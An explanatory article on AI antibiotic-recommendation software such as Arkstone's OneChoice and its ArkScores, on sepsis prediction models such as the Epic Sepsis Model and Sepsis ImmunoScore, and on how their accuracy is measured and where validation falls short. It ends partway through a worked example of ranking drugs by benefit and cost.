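# AI Infection Scores and Antibiotic Recommendations, and the Physician as Final Decision-Maker

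## How an infection is treated and what the software adds

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that helps clinicians make decisions by giving them patient-specific information or recommendations. CDS for antibiotics reads a patient's laboratory results and sometimes other parts of the record, scores the infection, and names a preferred regimen, meaning a drug with its dose, route, interval and duration. It usually lists alternatives as well. One commercial example is OneChoice, a report from the US company Arkstone, which physicians receive through the laboratories that test their patients' samples.

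Arkstone states in its help page *Is OneChoice a medical recommendation?* that the treating clinician always makes the final decision and may accept, modify or decline the recommendation. How much safety this adds depends on whether physicians notice wrong advice, and whether they still notice it when one regimen is listed at the top of the page.

### The questions behind a prescription

Antibiotic prescribing involves several decisions, which *The Four Moments of Antibiotic Decision Making* (2019), a poster from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists in order. The prescriber first asks whether the patient has an infection that requires antibiotics. If so, the prescriber orders cultures and chooses an empirical therapy, which is treatment that starts before the laboratory has identified the organism and the drugs that work against it. The choice depends on the likely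 organisms, the severity of the illness and the characteristics of the patient. On every later day, the prescriber asks whether to stop, narrow the treatment, or switch from a drip to tablets. The final decision is how long to treat. For outpatients, AHRQ advises the narrowest drug that treats the most likely bacteria, with the fewest side effects, for the shortest effective time.

To diagnose a urinary infection, a physician needs to know the patient's symptoms as well as the laboratory result, because bacteria in a urine sample do not always mean infection. They may have entered the cup from the skin (contamination), or they may live in the body without harming it (colonisation). The Minnesota Department of Health stresses in its training slides that physicians must tell both apart from a true urinary infection, and that non-specific symptoms make this difficult. Bacteria in the urine of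 a person without symptoms are called asymptomatic bacteriuria, which physicians mostly do not treat.

### From the first dose to the susceptibility results

How long a physician can wait for laboratory results depends on how ill the patient is. Sepsis, a life-threatening immune response to infection, leaves the least time. *Rapid Microbiological Diagnostics for Sepsis* (Harrison, Sohani and colleagues, 2026) puts its mortality at around 20–30%. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine and its partners, recommends giving antimicrobials, ideally within one hour, for septic shock and for probable or definite sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guideline panel suggests investigating rapidly, then giving antimicrobials within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and the patient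 is not in shock, it suggests withholding antimicrobials and monitoring the patient closely. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for all of these timings as very low.

The laboratory works to a slower clock. Harrison and colleagues give these approximate times for a blood culture:

| Step | Typical timing | What the physician learns |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the culture bottle | About 12 hours of incubation (median) | Something is growing |
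| Gram stain | Within an hour of growth | The broad type of bacterium |
| Rapid molecular panel | 1–3 hours after the Gram stain | Selected species and resistance genes |
| Conventional identification | 24–48 hours after growth | The species |
| Susceptibility testing | About 48–72 hours | Which drugs inhibit the organism |

Urine testing follows a similar course. Culture and susceptibility testing take 24–72 hours, according to *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026), which Arkstone staff co-wrote.

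In susceptibility testing, the laboratory grows the organism with antibiotics to see which ones inhibit it. A rapid molecular panel detects DNA, including that of resistance genes, which can make bacteria resistant to a class of drugs. The panel is much faster, but it finds only the genes on its list. As Harrison and colleagues explain, it misses resistance that arises in other ways, so the absence of a gene does not prove that a drug will work. The two methods occasionally disagree, and susceptibility testing remains the standard. However, Mayo Clinic Laboratories warns that susceptibility in the laboratory does not guarantee that the patient will respond.

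Delayed and excessive antibiotic treatment both do harm. Early treatment lowers mortality in septic shock, but only if the drug is active against the organism, and a first guess often misses resistant bacteria. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues cite an emergency-department cohort of feverish urinary infections caused by bacteria resistant to a major group of cephalosporins, in which the empirical regimen was inadequate in 63% of cases. Starting with a very broad antibiotic makes it more likely that resistant bacteria are covered, but it also raises the risk of drug toxicity and of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that can follow antibiotic use, and promotes further resistance, as *Evaluation of Q-linea ASTar rapid phenotypic antimicrobial susceptibility testing and potential impact* sets out. SCCM's panel suggests covering a specific multidrug-resistant organism only when the patient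 is at high risk of it, and recommends narrowing or stopping treatment once the organism and its susceptibilities are known. Antimicrobial stewardship is the organised effort in hospitals to treat infections effectively without using more antibiotics, or broader ones, than needed.

Faster results alone have a mixed record. Harrison and colleagues describe a large randomised trial in which a quicker identification method cut the wait from 56.5 to 38.5 hours but had no demonstrated effect on mortality. In another study, molecular testing brought patients to optimal therapy 18–24 hours sooner, but only when combined with a stewardship programme. Someone has to interpret the result and act on it, and many clinics and nursing homes have no infectious disease specialist to do that. Arkstone markets its software to them for this reason.

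### MYCIN, a program from the 1970s

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an early computer adviser on antibiotics, in the 1970s. A physician typed in answers to its questions, as the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows, and the program recommended drugs and doses from a knowledge base that specialists had helped to write. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis in which the organism had not yet been identified. Eight outside specialists rated prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease faculty, three trainees and the physicians who had treated the patients, without knowing who had written which or that one set came from a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty, and MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable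 organism. In one case, four of the specialists prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four rated that choice unacceptable, so whether advice counts as wrong can depend on which expert judges it. Despite its good ratings, MYCIN did not enter routine care. The evaluation used written case summaries, and Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and how the law would treat it. Having to type in every finding by hand probably also discouraged its use.

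### A sample report from 2022

This kind of software gets its data from the laboratory instead. In 2022, Arkstone published a sample OneChoice report for a fictional 82-year-old patient, Mary Johnson. The laboratory collected her urine on 21 September and had a result the next day. It used a molecular test, so the report lists resistance genes but no susceptibility results.

An "Infection Complexity" score of 5 appears near the top, on a scale from low to high. Arkstone's *What is the Infection Complexity ArkScore?* (2020) explains that the score reflects how hard it is to choose a single regimen given the organisms and resistance genes present, not how ill the patient is.

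The preferred regimen comes next: nitrofurantoin, 100 mg by mouth twice a day for 5 days, "for possible simple UTI" (urinary tract infection). The words "variable activity" follow the dose. The sheet has no definition of them, though a footnote warns that resistance varies and that the drug may fail. Three alternatives stand below:

- Fosfomycin, 3 g by mouth once, for a possible simple infection.
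- Levofloxacin, 250–750 mg by mouth daily for 7 days, with linezolid, 600 mg by mouth twice daily for 7–10 days, for a possible complicated infection.
- Meropenem, 1 g into a vein every 8 hours for 5 days, with vancomycin at no stated dose or duration, for a possible complicated infection.

So two of the three alternatives are for a different diagnosis. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues counted a urinary infection as complicated if the patient was male or pregnant, had a catheter, an abnormal urinary tract or a weakened immune system, or had caught the infection in a healthcare setting. A physician who moves down Mary Johnson's list is therefore partly deciding what she has, and the list leaves that decision open by labeling every option "possible".

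For a simple infection, the first two choices are conventional. Outpatient guidance from the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) lists nitrofurantoin, at the same dose and duration, as a first-line treatment. A hospital guide from Carilion Clinic, a Virginia health system, lists nitrofurantoin and single-dose fosfomycin against bacteria that make extended-spectrum beta-lactamase (ESBL), an enzyme that breaks down many penicillins and cephalosporins. It restricts both to uncomplicated infections.

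The sample then gives the reasoning in three boxes. Under "Why is this the OneChoice?", Arkstone writes that the organisms can cause disease in urine and that the test found resistance genes in seven classes. Three of these classes matter for treatment: resistance to beta-lactams, ESBL, and resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common drug for urinary infections. The second box, on when to treat, may be the most important text on the page. In it, Arkstone writes that asymptomatic bacteriuria does not typically need treatment, except in pregnancy or before planned urological procedures, and that detecting a microbe may not indicate infection. Arkstone also lists usual treatment durations, from 3 days for some drugs in simple infections to 14 days in complicated ones. In the third box, Arkstone writes that several microbes together may mean contamination or colonisation, that *Enterococcus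 faecium* may be naturally resistant to some drugs, and that nobody knows the ideal treatment for two of the other organisms.

A side column lists all five organisms, with the common pathogens in bold: *Actinobaculum schaalii*, *Aerococcus urinae*, *Enterococcus faecium*, *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella oxytoca*. It also shows an antimicrobial resistance score of 5 and no reported allergies. For nitrofurantoin, it shows an adverse reaction score of 3, nerve damage as a side effect, an interaction with antacids, and a heading for kidney- and liver-related dosing.

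According to the footnotes, the doses are for an adult with no medical history, normal weight, and normal kidney and liver function. A physician would have to check these assumptions in a woman of 82. The treatment targets the common pathogens, so it may not cover all five organisms. A second note describes the reasoning as "for education purposes only" and adds that nobody has examined the patient or reviewed her history. The laboratory's own pages follow, listing four organisms at more than 100,000 cells per millilitre and one at 10,000–49,999. They leave the choice of drug and dose to the physician, "based on all available data".

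This layout dates from 2022, and Arkstone has since changed both the product and its presentation. In August 2023 it announced a OneChoice report for microbiology results. The sample in *The result is not the decision*, Arkstone's current home page, starts from a urine culture of a 56-year-old woman with a sulfa allergy. The laboratory found one organism, *E. coli*, and listed drugs it was susceptible or resistant to. The complexity score is 1. The alternatives are now numbered, and the preferred regimen is labeled "Expert reviewed". The expert is a member of Arkstone's clinical team, not the treating physician. Arkstone's *What is OneChoice?* lists susceptibility results, age, sex, and pregnancy or breastfeeding status as possible inputs, in addition to the specimen source, organisms, resistance genes, allergies and diagnosis codes in the 2022 footnote. Both samples rank nitrofurantoin for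 5 days first, although the complexity score was 5 in the 2022 sample and is 1 in the current one, so the choice of drug evidently does not depend on the score alone.

### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight, either by following it when it is wrong or by missing what the software does not flag. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

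Suppose Mary Johnson had no symptoms and no other reason to be treated. A physician who prescribed nitrofurantoin because it was listed first would be over-relying on the report, even though the warning against treating such patients appears lower on the same page. Suppose instead that she had a simple bladder infection that nitrofurantoin would cure, but her physician, alarmed by five organisms and a score of 5, ordered meropenem and vancomycin. That physician would be under-relying on the report and exposing her to the risks of broad treatment for no benefit. Researchers often report concordance, the share of cases in which the physician's choice matches the software's recommendation. Both physicians chose badly, but the first choice would raise concordance and the second would lower it.

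## What an infection score measures

A physician who takes Mary Johnson's complexity score of 5 for a sign of grave illness is making an easy mistake, because many of the scores that hospital physicians see every day do describe how ill someone is. Clinicians and software companies use the word "severity" loosely for three different quantities:

| Quantity | Examples | How the number comes about |
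|---|---|---|
| How ill the patient is or will become | SOFA, NEWS2 | Points added up at the bedside or by the record system |
| How ill the patient is or will become | Severity result of the TriVerity blood test | An algorithm applied to gene activity in the blood |
| How probable sepsis is | Epic Sepsis Model, Sepsis ImmunoScore, TREWS | A statistical or machine-learning model applied to the patient's record |
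| How few treatment options remain | Infection Complexity and Antimicrobial Resistance ArkScores | A rating by Arkstone, with no published formula |

These quantities can differ widely in the same patient. A man in septic shock from an *E. coli* strain that any common antibiotic would kill could die within hours, but his treatment-complexity score would be low because many drugs would work. Mary Johnson without symptoms would be the opposite case. She would be well and need no antibiotics, but few drugs would be available if she did need them. A physician who mistook complexity for severity might overtreat her or, more dangerously, be reassured by the man's low score.

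### The ArkScores

ArkScore is Arkstone's name for a family of ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. The company now says the Infection Complexity ArkScore reflects "how clinically complex the patient's infection is", with higher ratings when treatment options are more limited. Its 2020 wording, which described the difficulty of choosing a single regimen, was harder to misread.

According to Arkstone's *What is the Antimicrobial Resistance ArkScore?*, the score reflects the level of resistance in the organisms found, and a high rating means fewer available antibiotics and greater risk to the patient. The risk is that treatment will fail, because a resistant infection is more likely to persist through the first drug. The score is the same whether the patient is walking about or on a ventilator. The third rating, the Adverse Reaction ArkScore, describes the drug. A lower number means a safer drug,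 judged by its known risks and by current warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Arkstone has sometimes blurred these distinctions. In an older announcement, it told physicians that the scores let them see "the severity of resistance genes". Arkstone's *Precision Guided Patient Care* says a low resistance score means "the less resistant the patient will be", although it is the bacteria that resist the drug. In the older announcement, a low resistance score meant more resistance and a high antibiotic score meant a safer drug. Arkstone has since reversed both scales, so a physician who learned the old ones and missed the change would read a resistance score of 5 as fairly good news.

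The inputs are the best guide to what the scores can measure. Arkstone's *What is ArkScore?* lists resistance genes, documented drug allergies, age, sex and the source of the infection as inputs. It does not list blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate or organ function, so a score calculated from those inputs cannot show whether a patient is in shock.

Arkstone attributes the rating to its clinical team, who review these factors together, and elsewhere credits artificial intelligence, machine learning and human quality assurance. On the 2022 sample report, it calls the methods "patent pending". Its descriptions of the scores give no formula or weights and don't explain how the algorithm's output and the reviewers' judgement combine. An outside physician therefore cannot recompute Mary Johnson's score of 5 or find out whether a second reviewer would have given her a 4.

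### How severity and probability scores are built

NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score that British hospitals use, is simple enough to calculate on paper. A nurse records the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation, any extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each reading adds 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. For example, a patient might be alert (0 points) and on room air (0), but breathing 26 times a minute (3), with a saturation of 95% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 88 (3), a pulse of 118 (2) and a temperature of 39.3 °C (2). The total is 11 out of a possible 20, and the threshold for an emergency assessment is 7.

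SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, works in the same way but relies more on laboratory tests. It assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a maximum of 24. Anyone with the chart can recalculate either score and see which reading contributed most. Neither score includes any evidence of infection, so a patient who is bleeding after surgery can also have a high NEWS2. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes both as valuable for judging severity and prognosis, but less able to detect the earliest phase of sepsis.

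TriVerity, a blood test from the US company Inflammatix, measures 29 messenger RNAs, the molecules that cells copy from active genes. Immune cells switch on different genes in response to bacteria than to viruses, and the pattern also changes as a patient deteriorates. An algorithm turns the pattern into three separate results, for bacterial infection, viral infection and severity. The severity result estimates the patient's need for intensive support, such as a ventilator, over the following week. Reporting the three separately at least makes them harder to confuse.

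Probability models use far more of the patient's record. Epic Systems held 42% of the US acute-care market for electronic records in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The first version of its Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in its training data.

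The second version, from 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's developers narrowed 900 candidate variables to 66, including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic shares the full details of the model's development only with customers.

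Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the US company Prenosis, is more like a laboratory test than an alarm because a clinician orders it once, for a patient with suspected sepsis who is already having a blood culture. The FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* describes 22 inputs, including vital signs, blood counts, kidney function and two markers of inflammation, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein. Twelve are required, and the clinician gets no score if any of them is still missing after three and a half hours. If any of the other ten are missing, the software estimates them from the remaining values. A random forest then averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees into a score from 0 to 100. The display lists which readings raised or lowered the score, so a physician can at least notice if an implausible blood pressure is responsible.

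A sepsis probability also reflects severity, because severity is part of the definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the current international definition, a patient has sepsis if a suspected infection comes with a rise of at least two SOFA points. Admission to intensive care, use of drugs to support blood pressure, and death all became more common as the ImmunoScore category rose. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues) reports a similar pattern for length of stay and mechanical ventilation. Treatment complexity is not tied to severity in this way.

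### Discrimination, thresholds and calibration

Researchers usually summarise a score's accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The ability to rank patients correctly is called discrimination. *Development and validation of a nutrition-integrated nomogram for predicting 28-day mortality* reports that, in a small group of sepsis patients, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.79 for distinguishing the 60 who died from the 60 who survived.

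To act on a score, a hospital has to choose a threshold above which somebody gets an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without it who score below. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity at the cost of specificity. The physician who receives an alert has a different question, which is how likely it is that this patient has sepsis. That number is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it also depends on prevalence, meaning how common sepsis is among the patients scored:

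PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and 5% of patients have sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis, and 40 of them trigger an alert. Of the 950 without sepsis, 10%, or 95, also trigger an alert. Only 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, so the PPV is about 30%. With the same model, the PPV would be 67% at a prevalence of 20% and 7% at a prevalence of 1%. Most alerts can therefore be false even when a model has good sensitivity and specificity, because most patients do not have sepsis.

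Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 of them will have the condition. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but every stated risk would be too low. Scores from 0 to 100 are easy to misread as percentages. FDA's summary for ImmunoScore warns that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, and the same caution applies to the Epic model.

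### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic model before independent researchers had published a thorough test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect score (1.0). At an alert threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV 12%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and about seven in eight alerts were false. Alerts appeared for nearly one in five patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

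This result differed from Epic's partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Epic later adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model.

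The model's performance also varied by hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later comparison of nine hospitals and some 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at the hospitals that most need help, where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several other conditions.

A more basic problem with the first version emerged in 2024. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a physician who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Michigan researchers analysed the model's scores for 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, with scores from every stage of the stay included, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. With only scores from before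 treatment began, this rate, known as the AUROC, was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. This matters if physicians are expected to check the software, because a high score that seems to confirm a physician's suspicion may only reflect that suspicion.

### The second version

Version 2 has done considerably better. The first independent test, in 2025, was in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, where the AUROC was 0.90, against 0.77 for the old model. Three broader evaluations followed in 2026, each covering hospital inpatients as well as emergency visits. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four US health systems, including MetroHealth, after each had tuned the model on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*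 (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, where the model was trained locally and run without showing clinicians the scores. A preprint by Tuttle and colleagues covers three hospitals near Boston, where clinicians also didn't see the scores but the model had no local tuning.

| Evaluation | Version | Hospital encounters | AUROC | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | PPV |
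|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2, tuned locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues (Sepsis-3) | 2, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the definitions of sepsis and the thresholds differ. The fairest comparison comes from the four-system study, which ran both versions on the same patients. The old model's AUROC was 0.65–0.84, and the new model did better at every site and every threshold. The new model also seems to depend less on physicians' own suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation), its AUROC fell only slightly, to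 0.80–0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they cut off the scores at the order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but a cutoff at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75.

Most alerts are still false. In the four-system study, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold score of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity, and 21% of all encounters reached it. Even at very high thresholds, the PPV never exceeded 50%.

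The same score also means different things in different hospitals. To reach 60% sensitivity, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those thresholds, a score of 25 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a physician who moves between hospitals cannot assume that a score means what it did before. Hospitals choose their own thresholds, as Epic pointed out in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, and a higher threshold delays alerts.

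High AUROCs also depend on who is in the sample. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank such patients below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for the whole sample. The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition the US government uses for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the one it uses for surveillance. Yet the PPV was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition.

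Tuttle and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the headline figures. Most studies take one score per hospital stay, usually the highest. In their own version of this method, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians can't select scores this way at the bedside, because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. This method also leaves out false alerts from earlier in a septic patient's stay. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert, which hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because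 early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

The other two teams also assessed individual scores and found a much smaller drop. Wong, Currey and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.75–0.86 over a four-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 over eight hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference. So may the methods of Tuttle and colleagues, who used a shortened form of SOFA to identify sepsis and averaged the results across the hours of the stay. So 0.62 probably understates the model's performance at a hospital that has tuned it. But all three studies found a low PPV when they counted individual scores, which are what a physician sees.

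The evidence is also partly circular, because researchers identify a suspected infection in the records by looking for a culture and antibiotics, both of which a physician has to order. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert looks more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since clinicians at their four sites could see the alerts. The effect is probably small, because they found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, and the silent test at Mass General Brigham produced a similar AUROC. But a patient with sepsis whom nobody cultured or treated would not count as a missed case in any of these studies. The studies also did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

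Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The version matters when interpreting overall assessments of the Epic model. TechTarget describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That objection is fair for version 2, but the result is still relevant to patients in hospitals that use version 1.

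### The scores that FDA authorised

FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024, through its route for new kinds of device. The validation covered 746 patients from three sites, and three physicians reviewed the charts to decide who had sepsis. With the majority's verdict as the reference, the AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76–0.86), above the required 0.75. With a rule of unanimity it was 0.84. The study also had to show that sepsis became more common from one risk category to the next, and the figures in Innolitics show how far the score is from a percentage:

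| Risk category | ImmunoScore | Patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–12.2 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 12.2–30.6 | 12.7% |
| High | 30.6–87.2 | 36.6% |
| Very high | 87.2–100 | 69.7% |

A patient with a score of 80 falls in the "high" category, where just over a third of patients had sepsis. These predictive values are still well above those of the Epic model, probably mainly because ImmunoScore is only for patients whose physician already suspects sepsis, and sepsis is more prevalent in that group. It therefore cannot help with a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

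Prenosis set the boundary between low and medium so that few cases of sepsis would fall below it, and accepted that half of the patients without sepsis would score above it. It based that rate on how many patients without sepsis already receive antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. Prenosis therefore used current prescribing, including its excess, as the standard to match. Another weakness is that the developers obtained procalcitonin and C-reactive protein values from frozen samples, because the hospitals did not routinely measure them. In a busy emergency department, a fresh result may come late or not at all.

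The FDA cleared TriVerity in January 2025. The test gives three results, and each needs its own evidence. Showing that the test distinguishes bacterial from viral infection well would not show that its severity result predicts who will need intensive care. A physician deciding whether to admit someone needs evidence for the severity result.

Arkstone's descriptions of the ArkScores contain no accuracy figures of this kind. To produce them, the company would first have to say what a high score predicts. An Infection Complexity score of 5 might mean that the first regimen is likely to fail, or that specialists would disagree about which drug to use. Each claim would need a different study to test it. For now, physicians can best use the score as a reason to read the list of organisms and resistance genes it is based on.

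## How treatment options are ranked

The complexity score does not explain why nitrofurantoin is ranked first on Mary Johnson's report. Developers use at least five methods to rank antibiotics, and each is prone to different errors.

| Method | What puts a regimen first |
|---|---|
| Approved answers | Experts have already chosen it for the same combination of findings |
| Benefit minus harm | It has the best balance between the chance of a cure and the side effects, resistance and expense |
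| Predicted resistance with a cut-off | It is a preferred drug, and the predicted risk of resistance is below a limit |
| Learning from past treatment | Physicians gave it to similar patients, or similar patients did better on it |
| Language model | It is the answer the model generates from a written description of the case |

### Answers that experts approved earlier

OneChoice reuses recommendations that infectious disease experts working for Arkstone have approved. The fullest account of the method is *Internal Validation of a Machine Learning-Based CDSS for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (2025), whose authors include the company's co-founder, Ari Frenkel. (CDSS stands for clinical decision support system.)

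When a laboratory result arrives, the software checks whether its database already contains exactly the same combination of findings and patient details. If an item is new, or if familiar items appear in a new combination, the case goes to Arkstone's experts, who decide the recommendation. A combination counts as "fully trained" only after at least two complete rounds of this review, with different experts repeating the approval. It then gets "Auto-approve" status, which means the software can release the same recommendation for the next matching patient without expert review. Arkstone periodically sends old combinations back to the experts so that they can catch errors and outdated guidance.

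The software can propose only treatments that the experts have entered, so it cannot invent a regimen. The options therefore appear to be ranked by the experts' judgement rather than by a calculation that a physician could check. Arkstone calls the system machine learning, but it is more like a library of approved answers than like the sepsis models.

The 100% accuracy reported in the validation means that the software could tell whether it had seen the data before. Neither test behind that figure checked whether it recommended the right drug. In one test, the researchers uploaded 111 names of organisms, resistance genes and other items from six commercial test panels, putting each name in brackets so that the database could not already contain it. Over nine training sessions and 1,110 tests, the software always distinguished the names it had been trained on from the new ones. In the other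 test, they took all 1,401 results that 66 laboratories had sent on 1 August 2024, of which 238 were negative and 1,163 positive. The software classed 519 of the positive reports as fully trained and 644 as not, and three infectious disease specialists agreed with every classification.

A third test did examine the recommendations. Reviewers who had not written them answered six questions about each of the 644 reports that were not fully trained. The questions covered the choice of organisms to treat, the drug's activity, the dose, the duration, whether a better therapy existed, and whether the report ignored an organism that mattered. The reviewers found no major discrepancies and 100 minor ones (15.5%):

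- In 34 reports, the dose or interval lacked formal FDA approval or varied between references.
- In 35, the reviewers thought another antibiotic or combination could have been considered.
- In 20, the report did not address organisms that may or may not have been causing disease.
- In 11, the recommended antibiotic was not the one that experts typically prefer.

This result is reassuring, with some qualifications. Only a missed pathogen or an ineffective drug counted as a major error. A wrong dose counted as minor, although it can seriously harm a patient with failing kidneys. Even if that Thursday was typical, finding no major errors in 644 reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. At least four of the authors work for Arkstone, and the article lists Frenkel among those responsible for validation.

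The larger gap is that the article gives no discrepancy rate for the 519 reports that qualified for automatic release, which can reach a physician without a new expert review. Arkstone's experts had just worked on all 644 reports in the third test. The recommendations in the 519 reports may be just as good, since experts had approved each of them at least twice, but that evidence is indirect. The share of such reports should also grow as the database fills up. On the day of the test, 233 of the 644 combinations had already been through one round of training, and another 267 were more than 90% similar to known ones.

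A physician who sees "Expert reviewed" on an automatically released OneChoice report should understand that the expert reviewed the same combination of findings for earlier patients and may never have seen this patient's case.

The method typically fails when a mistake gets through two approvals, because the software then repeats it for every matching patient until the next review. The match, like the ArkScores, does not use vital signs, so a woman in shock could get the same recommendation as one who is well.

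### Weighing benefit against harm

A calculated ranking usually starts with coverage, the probability that a drug is active against the organism causing the infection. If the organism is unknown, developers can estimate coverage from local records. *Application of the Weighted-Incidence Syndromic Combination Antibiogram (WISCA)* describes how researchers did this for children with cancer who had a fever and low white blood cell counts. They averaged the drug's chance of working against each organism, weighted by how often that organism causes the infection.

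Suppose *E. coli* causes 70% of urinary infections in a town, *Klebsiella* 20% and *Enterococcus* 10%, and that drug A is active against 85% of the *E. coli*, 80% of the *Klebsiella* and 45% of the *Enterococcus*. Drug A's coverage is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.80.

Ranking by coverage alone would nearly always put the broadest drug first. The score therefore has to subtract a cost for side effects, expense and the resistance that the drug promotes. Part of that cost falls on future patients, and physicians tend to discount it. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* notes that concern for the individual patient often leads them to start with a broad drug. A simple invented score would be:

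score = benefit × coverage − cost

Here benefit is a number for how much effective treatment matters to this patient. It is low for a mild bladder infection, which may clear up by itself, and high for septic shock. Take three invented drugs:

| Drug | Coverage | Cost | Score at benefit 0.5 | Score at benefit 1 | Score at benefit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.02 | **0.38** | 0.78 | 2.38 |
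| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.35 | **0.80** | 2.60 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.72 | **2.66** |

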